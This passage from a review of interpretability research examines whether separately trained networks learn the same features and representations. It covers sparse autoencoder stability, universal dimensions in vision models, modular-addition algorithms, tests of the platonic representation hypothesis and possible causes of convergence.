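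To show whether two networks have the same features, this method should at least find the same features when applied twice to one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, differed. Each dictionary had 32,768 features. They paired features across the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoders and the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

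Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and the share fell to 30 percent for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Training more autoencoders matched more features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a network uses.

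The shared percentage depends heavily on the autoencoder, though. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on large activations instead of a fixed k, had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK autoencoders at each of three settings. The share of features that recurred in all three autoencoders was 64 percent for k = 64, 56 percent for k = 128 and 3 percent for k = 256. Most features at k = 256 hardly ever became active, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent recurred.

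The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one design, the share of closely matching features was 2 percent after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet after only 5 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations nearly as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features that another run would also find.

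### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

Some features fail to recur, but this would matter less if the network hardly relied on them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

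The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The researchers compared the importance of stable and unstable features by deleting some from the reconstructed activations and passing the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often, so they deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

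Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Two autoencoders might divide the same subspace along different directions, just as two maps can locate the same places using different axes. The main directions among one run's unstable features also captured much of the variation among another run's. This is weak evidence by itself, because the unstable features effectively spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run did almost as well on another run, so these features do seem to come from particular regions of activation space.

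An experiment with artificial data shows how this could happen. The researchers built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 of them pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove all unstable features in real language models have the same origin.

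They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, although automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. So a high-scoring description is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), makes a stronger case for universal features. It assumes that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set, called a dictionary, and examines whether a different dictionary could replace it. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might invent one word for the two together. To describe a tree alone, they would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more useful. The paper proves more generally that if the inputs combine the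 atomic features in enough different ways, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

According to the theory, small dictionaries should contain the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. With principal component analysis, which takes the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

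These results don't necessarily contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Common features might recur across runs, while larger dictionaries add rarer ones that differ between runs. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because it predicted stability only modestly in the experiments by Lim and colleagues. A feature's closeness to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted stability better. To the researchers' surprise, features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones.

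All these studies compare dictionaries for the same network, so they test the method more than universality. For different language models, the evidence is again stronger for similar subspaces than for matching individual features. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that the models' features spanned similar spaces.

### What 162 vision models have in common

With tens of thousands of features per network, matching them across many networks is impractical. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used a coarser description to compare 162 vision models. They took each model's second-to-last-layer representations of 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and proceeded as follows:

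1. Convert the distance between each pair of photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, which gives a kernel S.
2. Approximate S as WWᵀ, where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to food, for example.
3. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with those of another, and score each pair by its squared cosine similarity.
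4. Calibrate the scores by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues do, and average each dimension's scores over the other 161 models.

The resulting score, the dimension's universality, ranged from almost zero to 0.54 across all 8,100 dimensions. Repeating the factorisation on a single model typically gave an agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension was well below the practical maximum. The researchers compared the average universality, about 0.20, with several controls.

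| Representation | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because the calibration sets low scores to zero but keeps the few that are high by chance. More surprisingly, the last row shows that untrained networks agree with one another about as much as trained ones do, though the two figures come from different sets of networks and so aren't strictly comparable. Architecture and the statistics of the photographs can apparently produce a lot of agreement without learning. Training clearly changes what networks agree on, since untrained networks have little in common with trained ones.

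To find out what the universal dimensions represent, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions. Raters saw no common property in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 percent of the most universal. They judged that 80 percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by an object or concept, sometimes along with a visual property such as colour. Individual raters often disagreed, but a separate analysis based on word meanings gave the same pattern. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, 78 percent of the variation in weights was between kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, 71 percent was between photographs of the same kind.

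These results are for the late layers. Earlier layers had higher universality scores, although each depth has its own comparison set, and raters labelled only 3 percent of the dimensions near the input as purely conceptual. The universal dimensions also do not dominate a model's kernel, since removing one worsened the approximation of the kernel no more, on average, than removing a model-specific one. Models therefore agree on many object concepts but differ in much of the rest of their geometry.

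Mahner and colleagues then looked for training choices that could explain why some models had more universal dimensions than others. A model's average universality was unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet (a rank correlation of −0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet pictures, architecture had no significant effect. Models trained on a much larger version of ImageNet didn't score higher either. Seven models trained to match pictures with captions had similar scores, even though their training collections differed.

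The training task did matter in one comparison of networks that shared an architecture and training pictures but were trained on different tasks. All had low universality, but those that learned to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and the type of task accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. Very narrow training data may matter too, since a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.106 for one trained on ImageNet. Several other comparisons were small. Among ten networks trained without labels, one family of objectives gave scores 1.76 standard deviations higher than the alternatives, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study is fairly good evidence against accuracy and size as explanations, but much weaker evidence against the training objective.

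Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted recordings from IT cortex in two macaques that saw the same photographs. The correlation between a model's universality and its prediction accuracy was 0.74. Among untrained networks it was 0.06, so agreement between networks does not by itself indicate similarity to the brain. Within each trained model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half.

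Universality also predicted how well a model matched people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, with a correlation of 0.76. Here the untrained networks showed a similar correlation, 0.67, although their predictions were barely better than chance. When researchers trained nine models further to match human similarity judgements, universality rose in eight of them.

The correlation with IT cortex hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model's dimensions followed kinds of object, so agreement on those kinds doesn't seem enough to explain it. They couldn't establish whether models agree on fine structure within a kind, because with only 12 photographs of each kind, the scores were indistinguishable from chance. The method also can't separate features in superposition, so some of the model-specific dimensions may be mixtures of features that other models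 also have.

### Different solutions to the same arithmetic

Researchers can compare whole algorithms only in networks small enough for them to work out what the networks compute. They often use networks that add numbers modulo a prime p. Zhong's group and Moisescu-Pareja's group disagree about whether such networks use one algorithm or two, in a dispute that involves the case p = 59, where numbers wrap around like hours on a 59-hour clock. Even networks that use the same algorithm can have different features.

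In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network did this for p = 113. It placed each number a on several circles, at the angle 2πka/p, with a different whole number k, called the frequency, for each circle. It then used standard trigonometric identities to combine the angles of the two inputs a and b, and gave each possible answer c a score that depended on

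cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score is largest when c is the correct answer. With one frequency, wrong answers can score almost as high. For p = 59 and k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding up several frequencies widens the gap, because numbers close together on one circle are usually further apart on another.

For p = 59, any of the 29 distinct frequencies works, and networks that start from different random weights tend to learn different ones. On the circle with frequency 1, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58. With frequency 2, they are 29 and 30. If one network used only frequency 1 and another used only frequency 2, they would share no nearest neighbours, and their linear CKA would be zero because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. Both networks would still be doing the same calculation, but with the numbers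 in a different order around the circle.

Two networks that each use several frequencies may still share few or none. If each picked five of the 29 at random, they would have none in common about 36 percent of the time. If they shared one, and each network's five were equally strong, their CKA would be 0.2. Similarity scores can therefore miss a common algorithm altogether, and they can also be high for networks that work differently.

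Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of all 120 ways to reorder five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that networks trained on such groups learn a matrix for each operation, such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. A group usually has several basic families of matrices with this property, much as modular addition has several frequencies. Networks learned different families, in different orders, between training runs. The researchers called their evidence for universality mixed because they could describe the set of solutions that networks use but could not predict which ones a particular network would learn.

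Even that common set is in dispute. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six items and described a different algorithm, based on smaller groups within the full group of reorderings. Researchers disagree about the algorithm in networks this small, so they have little basis yet for saying that two large language models use the same one.

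## The platonic representation hypothesis and its tests

The boldest claim about convergence concerns the geometry of large networks' representations, which researchers can compare without knowing which algorithms the networks use. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". A statistical model of reality here means a representation of how probable the events behind the data are, separately and together. The platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, networks trained on enough of them learn to represent the things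 that cast them.

The hypothesis claims that separately trained networks have similar representations, and that the similarity grows as networks become more capable. It also claims that this happens across modalities, so a network trained only on text comes to resemble one trained only on images. Its fourth claim is that the networks are all approaching a model of reality. The first three claims could be true without the fourth, since networks might all converge on a representation that reflects something other than reality, such as the habits of the people who build them.

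### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could solve on a varied benchmark, then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores within each group, using photographs of places. The most capable models had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. The set included networks with random weights, which may account for some of that variation. Mahner and colleagues later found no relation between a vision model's accuracy on ImageNet and the universality of its dimensions, though they measured capability and similarity differently.

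To compare vision models with language models, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, and the relation was roughly linear. More capable vision models also matched language models better. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, scored higher than models trained on pictures alone, but its score fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

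The scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest pictures had captions among its ten nearest captions, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

Scores for networks of the same modality help to interpret this number. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that on the Wikipedia pictures, pairs of vision models scored up to 0.54, pairs of language models about 0.5, and pairs of one vision model and one language model up to 0.14. Even networks that process identical inputs score far below 1, so 0.14 is about a quarter of what one could realistically expect. With cleaner captions, the cross-modal score rose above 0.3, which was higher than the score between CLIP's own picture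 and caption representations, even though CLIP is trained to match the two.

Huh and colleagues also stated several limits to the hypothesis. Their mathematical argument requires every observation to keep all the information about the event it records, so that one could convert a picture into its caption and back without loss. Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that similarity might rise only to a cap set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of the models. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did raise the similarity scores.

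"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts convergence only among systems that perform well on many tasks, since a program that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only steers a car. The paper also notes that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The resemblance would then depend on what designers chose to build, and would be weak evidence about capable systems in general.

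### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions using 204 pairs of models from three families of language models and five of vision models. The number of units in a layer ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. CKA scores between unrelated networks vary widely across that range, so the researchers calibrated each score against scores computed with shuffled captions.

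Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, so capability accounted for about a fifth of the variation in CKA, compared with about three quarters before. The correlation for Procrustes similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were, since a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian representation hypothesis", that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships, which they regard as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis. Networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow. Video models gave a similar result.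 For the two largest, neighbour agreement rose with the language model's capability, whereas the smaller ones had low scores with every language model.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend in CKA. The procedure takes the best score over all pairs of layers, once for the correct captions and once for the shuffled ones. Suppose one pair of layers has no real match but a high chance level, so it scores 0.6 with both sets of captions. Another pair scores 0.5 with the correct captions and 0.1 with the shuffled ones. The best score is 0.6 for both sets, so the calibrated score is zero, although the second pair would get 0.44 by itself.

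In one family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of individual models, without comparing any two. When they used a fixed middle or final layer instead, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. A fixed layer avoids the search that inflates scores, but it can miss the layers that match best. It therefore remains uncertain whether the overall geometry of image and text networks becomes more similar as they grow.

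### Larger collections and newer models

The nearest-neighbour trend persists after calibration, but it also depends on how many items the networks have to tell apart. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. When the collection grew to 15 million pictures and captions from the web, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour.

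Larger collections make the test harder for any two networks, but pairs of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that truly converged representations would agree regardless of the collection's size. Most of the remaining matches they inspected in the large collections were near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed.

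The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size. The advantage of stronger language models was also clear with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, disappeared with ten among a million, and returned with 10,000 among a million. In smaller experiments with video and sound, scores also fell as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was fixed.

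The researchers then tested 55 language models in all on the original 1,024 items to check whether the trend had continued in newer models. They fitted a line to the scores of the models in the 2024 study and used it to predict the scores of models that had since outperformed them. On benchmarks of science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the new models' average score for every one of them (R² between −1.75 and −0.58, where 0 would match that guess). The newer models' similarity to DINOv2 seemed to have levelled off.

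The trend partly continued for two measures closer to ordinary text prediction (R² = 0.30 and 0.49). Recent models score close to the maximum on such measures, so Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the reasoning benchmarks. They tried four sizes of DINOv2 but did not test what happens when newer vision and language models improve together.

Poor captions may explain part of the levelling off. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated each language model's similarity score with its results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 for the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened those descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so detail alone doesn't explain the difference.

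These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. Similarity can rise with capability across old and new models together even if it has levelled off among the newest, and Herbst and colleagues did not test whether the trend among older models predicts the newer ones. They also used collections of 1,024 items, so their result doesn't show that agreement on finer distinctions is growing.

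Similarity to the vision model correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on science questions, but did not correlate significantly with accuracy on arithmetic problems. Huh and colleagues had found that the better-aligned models of 2024 scored higher on arithmetic. If the newer result is right, similarity between image and text networks may reflect knowledge about the kinds of things that appear in pictures rather than general capability.

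### Local or coarse agreement

Gröger and colleagues call the agreement that survives calibration local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Local and coarse agreement are hard to distinguish in a collection of 1,024 items, because ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues argue that at that size the test mainly detects shared categories, and that agreement falls sharply once neighbourhoods are small enough to be local in a stricter sense.

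They examined the difference more directly with ImageNet, whose pictures are sorted into categories. An AI model captioned the pictures in up to 500 words each, and the researchers compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. They expressed the similarity between image and text networks as a percentage of the similarity between two vision models. The result was 83 to 92 percent by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest directions of variation, but only 51 to 58 percent by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances.

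When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each representation, the RSA score between image and text networks was 0.75. Adding the weaker directions lowered it to 0.55. Adding them did not reduce the agreement between networks of the same modality, so they weren't just noise. Longer captions improved the match between image and text networks until they reached between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference. Missing detail in the captions therefore seems to explain only part of the gap between the two modalities.

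However, one of their results indicates that image and text networks agree on some detail within categories, though not enough to pick out the same ten neighbours from 15 million items. For pictures within a single category, RSA between image and text networks was 77 to 85 percent of the level for two vision models. If the networks shared only categories, this figure should have been close to zero. For the average positions of whole categories, RSA was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

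At least part of the collapse comes from the stricter test. Shi and colleagues show that when the ten nearest items are closer to the query, a smaller disagreement about distance can change the neighbour list. But the stricter test doesn't explain why alignment between networks of the same modality fell much less in the same large collections, which suggests that image and text networks differ more at short distances.

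*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the surviving agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The trend with capability weakened when the linked items also had to be at similar distances. But every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those that image and text networks shared. Most of the apparently global agreement was therefore agreement about nearest neighbours.

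Researchers also dispute whether the remaining gap will close. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map could align existing image and text representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become. The mismatch also seems to affect performance, since systems that combined better-aligned image and text networks made fewer errors on tasks that people find simple. Huh and colleagues had acknowledged that similarity might have a limit but did not know whether that limit would be important.

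### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same things in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match their representations without knowing which ones correspond, much as one can line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make this possible. Success would be strong evidence of shared geometry, because the matching would rely almost entirely on the shape of each set of vectors.

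Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, achieved it for text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. It trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space into the other's, passing through a common space in between. No correct translations are available during training, so the network has to satisfy indirect requirements:

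1. A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, should be unable to distinguish them from genuine ones.
2. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
3. Passages that were similar before translation should be about equally similar afterwards.

The researchers then translated the vectors of new passages and searched 8,192 genuine vectors for the closest match to each. The closest match belonged to the correct passage in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five text models were built on the same type of network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For models built on different types of network, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but vec2vec's translations were matched to the correct passage at least 82 percent of the time.

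The method is much less reliable outside these conditions. The researchers trained the translators on Wikipedia passages and people's questions about them. On medical records, accuracy for models of different types ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For translations to and from CLIP, which was also trained on images, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81 percent with 50,000 vectors from the first model and 1 percent with 10,000. Removing either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy to zero. Even when all the requirements were met, training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

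Jha and colleagues call their claim the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", but it covers only networks with the same objective and modality. Within those limits, the evidence is good. Their translator regularly identified the right passage among 8,192, which it could not have done by recognising only the topic. This result fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that networks of the same modality still agree in very large collections, but it doesn't show that image and text networks agree to the same degree.

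Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder task of matching pictures with text. For each category, such as cats or trucks, they averaged the vectors of all its pictures and, separately, the vectors of several phrases describing it. They then looked for the pairing of picture averages with text averages that made the distances within one set most similar to those within the other. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings. The best combinations of models matched 80 percent of the categories correctly in one collection of pictures and 100 percent in another, where random pairing would average 10 percent.

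The search has to find the best pairing, or something very close to it. In one comparison, the exact solution was always correct, while faster methods that found only a good pairing averaged 38 percent accuracy or less. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues first used the known answers to select categories whose distances agreed well across the two models. They could then match up to about 40 categories accurately, but this shows only that such subsets exist. They acknowledge that existing models can't be used to match arbitrary pictures and texts blindly, partly because abstract concepts may have no counterpart in pictures.

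Averaging also removes the differences between pictures in the same category. A correct match therefore shows that the two networks arrange categories similarly, which Koepke and colleagues accept, but it isn't evidence against their claim that the networks diverge on finer distinctions.

### Convergence in world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. World models test the hypothesis differently because they have to represent how things behave as well as how they look. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several world models with the same overall design but different vision networks. They kept each vision network fixed while a second network, the predictor, learned to forecast the vision network's activations at the next step. They trained the models on five simulated tasks, including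 steering through a maze and moving a rope.

The researchers used the predictor that planned best overall, which was based on a small version of DINOv2, as a reference point. Over ten rounds of training, predictors based on two other vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to it on most tasks. The predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from their vision networks, since they usually agreed less after the first round than the vision networks did, and their agreement often rose by the tenth. Over that time, the predictors' activations did not generally become more like those of their own vision networks, so learning to predict seems to have produced a new similarity.

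Architecture seems to affect convergence separately from capability. The predictor based on ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not converge with the others. It also planned poorly on several tasks, which could explain the difference, since the platonic hypothesis predicts convergence among capable models. But in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than the predictors based on larger versions of DINOv2, and its similarity to the reference was still the lowest. Similarity also did not always keep rising with more training, since between about the 20th and 50th rounds it rose, fell or stayed level depending on the model and the task.

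The researchers also used stitching, joining the first half of one predictor to the second half of another and training small networks to connect them. In the maze, a combination of the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 100 percent for each predictor alone. On a harder task with a wall, the same combination succeeded in 62 percent. The first half of the MAE predictor joined to the second half of the SigLIP predictor succeeded in 72 percent of attempts in the maze but never in the wall task. Smith and colleagues showed with image classifiers that stitching can succeed for reasons unrelated to shared information. Planning several steps ahead is a more demanding test than classification, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and errors accumulate.

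These world models shared a predictor design, an objective and training environments, and differed only in their vision networks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a common prediction task can make representations more similar, but it doesn't show that world models with different designs and experience would converge. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies that question mathematically. It treats world models as transducers, abstract machines that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, and looks for a smallest model of the dynamics that different machines might share.

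### Agreement and reality

All these experiments compare networks with each other, so they only indirectly test the claim that networks converge on a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It suggests, more modestly, that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. For a language model, that structure includes what people choose to write about, along with their errors and omissions. Koepke and colleagues similarly expect networks trained on overlapping material from the internet to agree broadly on categories.

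They prefer a different idea, from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes, so their worlds overlap only in part. On this view, image and text networks have separate representations of the same world that agree in broad outline.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the cap that Huh and colleagues proposed also allows networks with different inputs to stop short of full agreement. Their predictions would differ more clearly if images and text carried nearly the same information. The platonic hypothesis predicts that the gap between sufficiently capable networks would then almost close, but in the ImageNet experiment the gap stopped shrinking even with multi-paragraph captions. A defender could reply that several hundred words still leave out much of a photograph, or that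 the networks were not yet capable enough.

Simulated environments would allow a more direct test, because the simulator records exactly where everything is. Researchers could measure whether better world models come closer to the geometry of those true states, as well as to each other. Li, Ma and colleagues instead used another trained network as their reference, which they say should not be mistaken for the platonic ideal.

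## Why separately trained networks might come to agree

Separately trained networks might agree because the world limits how they can represent it well. Huh and colleagues propose three causes that arise from learning itself: few solutions work for many tasks at once, larger networks get closer to the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. Networks could also agree because people copy designs and train them on overlapping data. All five causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

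| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Would it bind a system trained far from human data? |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks leave few solutions | Networks trained on more tasks agree more, even with no task in common | Yes, if its tasks depend on the same aspects of the world |
| Larger networks reach the optimum | With a fixed objective, size alone increases agreement | Only if its objective has the same optimum |
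| Training favours simple solutions | Networks agree even on tasks that many different representations could solve | Yes, if the same solutions are simple for it |
| Training data overlap | Agreement falls as the data diverge, and extends to the data's errors and omissions | No |
| Researchers copy designs | Networks with unusual designs stay apart, however capable they are | No |

### Tasks, size and simplicity

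Each task rules out representations that lack the information it requires, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in an artificial setting with 5,075 real cities. Small language models learned up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two numbered cities, without ever seeing the cities' coordinates. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like structures, while the angle task produced a two-dimensional surface. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when Park compared only networks with no task in common. Their similarity, measured by CKA, levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers.

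The single-task networks were also accurate (apart from one task that no network could learn alone, which Park left out), so better performance doesn't explain the difference. But all the tasks were calculations on the same coordinates, and all the networks had the same architecture. Training on more tasks produced agreement here because the tasks depended on the same facts. A system that never had to distinguish dogs from wolves wouldn't need to represent the difference.

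The argument from size assumes that each objective has a best representation. Small networks may be unable to express it, and each may fall short in a different way. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs. Widening the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units made the two networks' representations more similar. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between a vision model's size and the universality of its dimensions. The results are compatible because Roeder and colleagues kept the objective and data fixed, while Mahner's models differed in both.

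A larger network can also express more ways of fitting the same data, which by itself should make agreement less likely. Huh and colleagues therefore add a bias towards simple solutions to their explanation. Some of this bias is deliberate, such as a penalty on large weights, and some seems to come from the training process. The two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues show how such a bias could lead to agreement, since the smallest weights that solve a task allow only one kernel. However, what counts as simple depends on the network. For example, a repeating pattern is easier to represent with units that compute sine waves.

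### Data and designs that people share

Two networks can share a human influence even if they have no training pictures in common. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that ordinary photographs capture only the wavelengths human eyes detect, usually from the height of a standing person. Sound recordings are similarly fitted to human hearing. Agreement between text and image networks might therefore reflect how the human brain organises what it receives. Mahner's captioned-picture models had similar universality despite their different training collections, so networks don't seem to need identical data. However, people had chosen what to photograph in every collection.

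Shared training methods could also give networks' representations a common shape. Ramidi and Scharp note that many methods pull matching items together and spread everything else over the surface of a sphere, whatever the items are. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that designs that run well on the available chips tend to win out, which further limits how much networks differ. Architecture seems to matter too, since untrained vision networks agree among themselves and the ResNet-based world model remained unlike the others. But architecture alone can't explain what trained networks agree on, because untrained networks share little of it.

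If networks converge mainly because of their tasks and a preference for simplicity, a system trained on non-human data should still form some familiar concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts. There is little reason to expect this if they converge mainly because they share data and designs. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations in large networks, because people produced or selected nearly all the data available for training them.

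### What a network could learn from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which networks would have to agree. The world is a sequence of separate events, each with an observation such as a picture or a word. A contrastive learner receives positive pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, and negative pairs, which are drawn at random from the whole sequence. It assigns each observation a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores separate positive from negative pairs as well as possible.

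Let P(a,b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b. For a negative pair, the probability is P(a)P(b), because the two draws are independent. If a share q of all pairs is positive, the odds that the pair (a,b) is positive are

q P(a,b) / [(1 − q) P(a) P(b)].

The best possible score is the logarithm of these odds, so the inner product approaches

ln[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + ln[q / (1 − q)].

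The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, zero if as often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair. With enough data and a large enough network, the learner's kernel is therefore the table of PMI values plus a constant.

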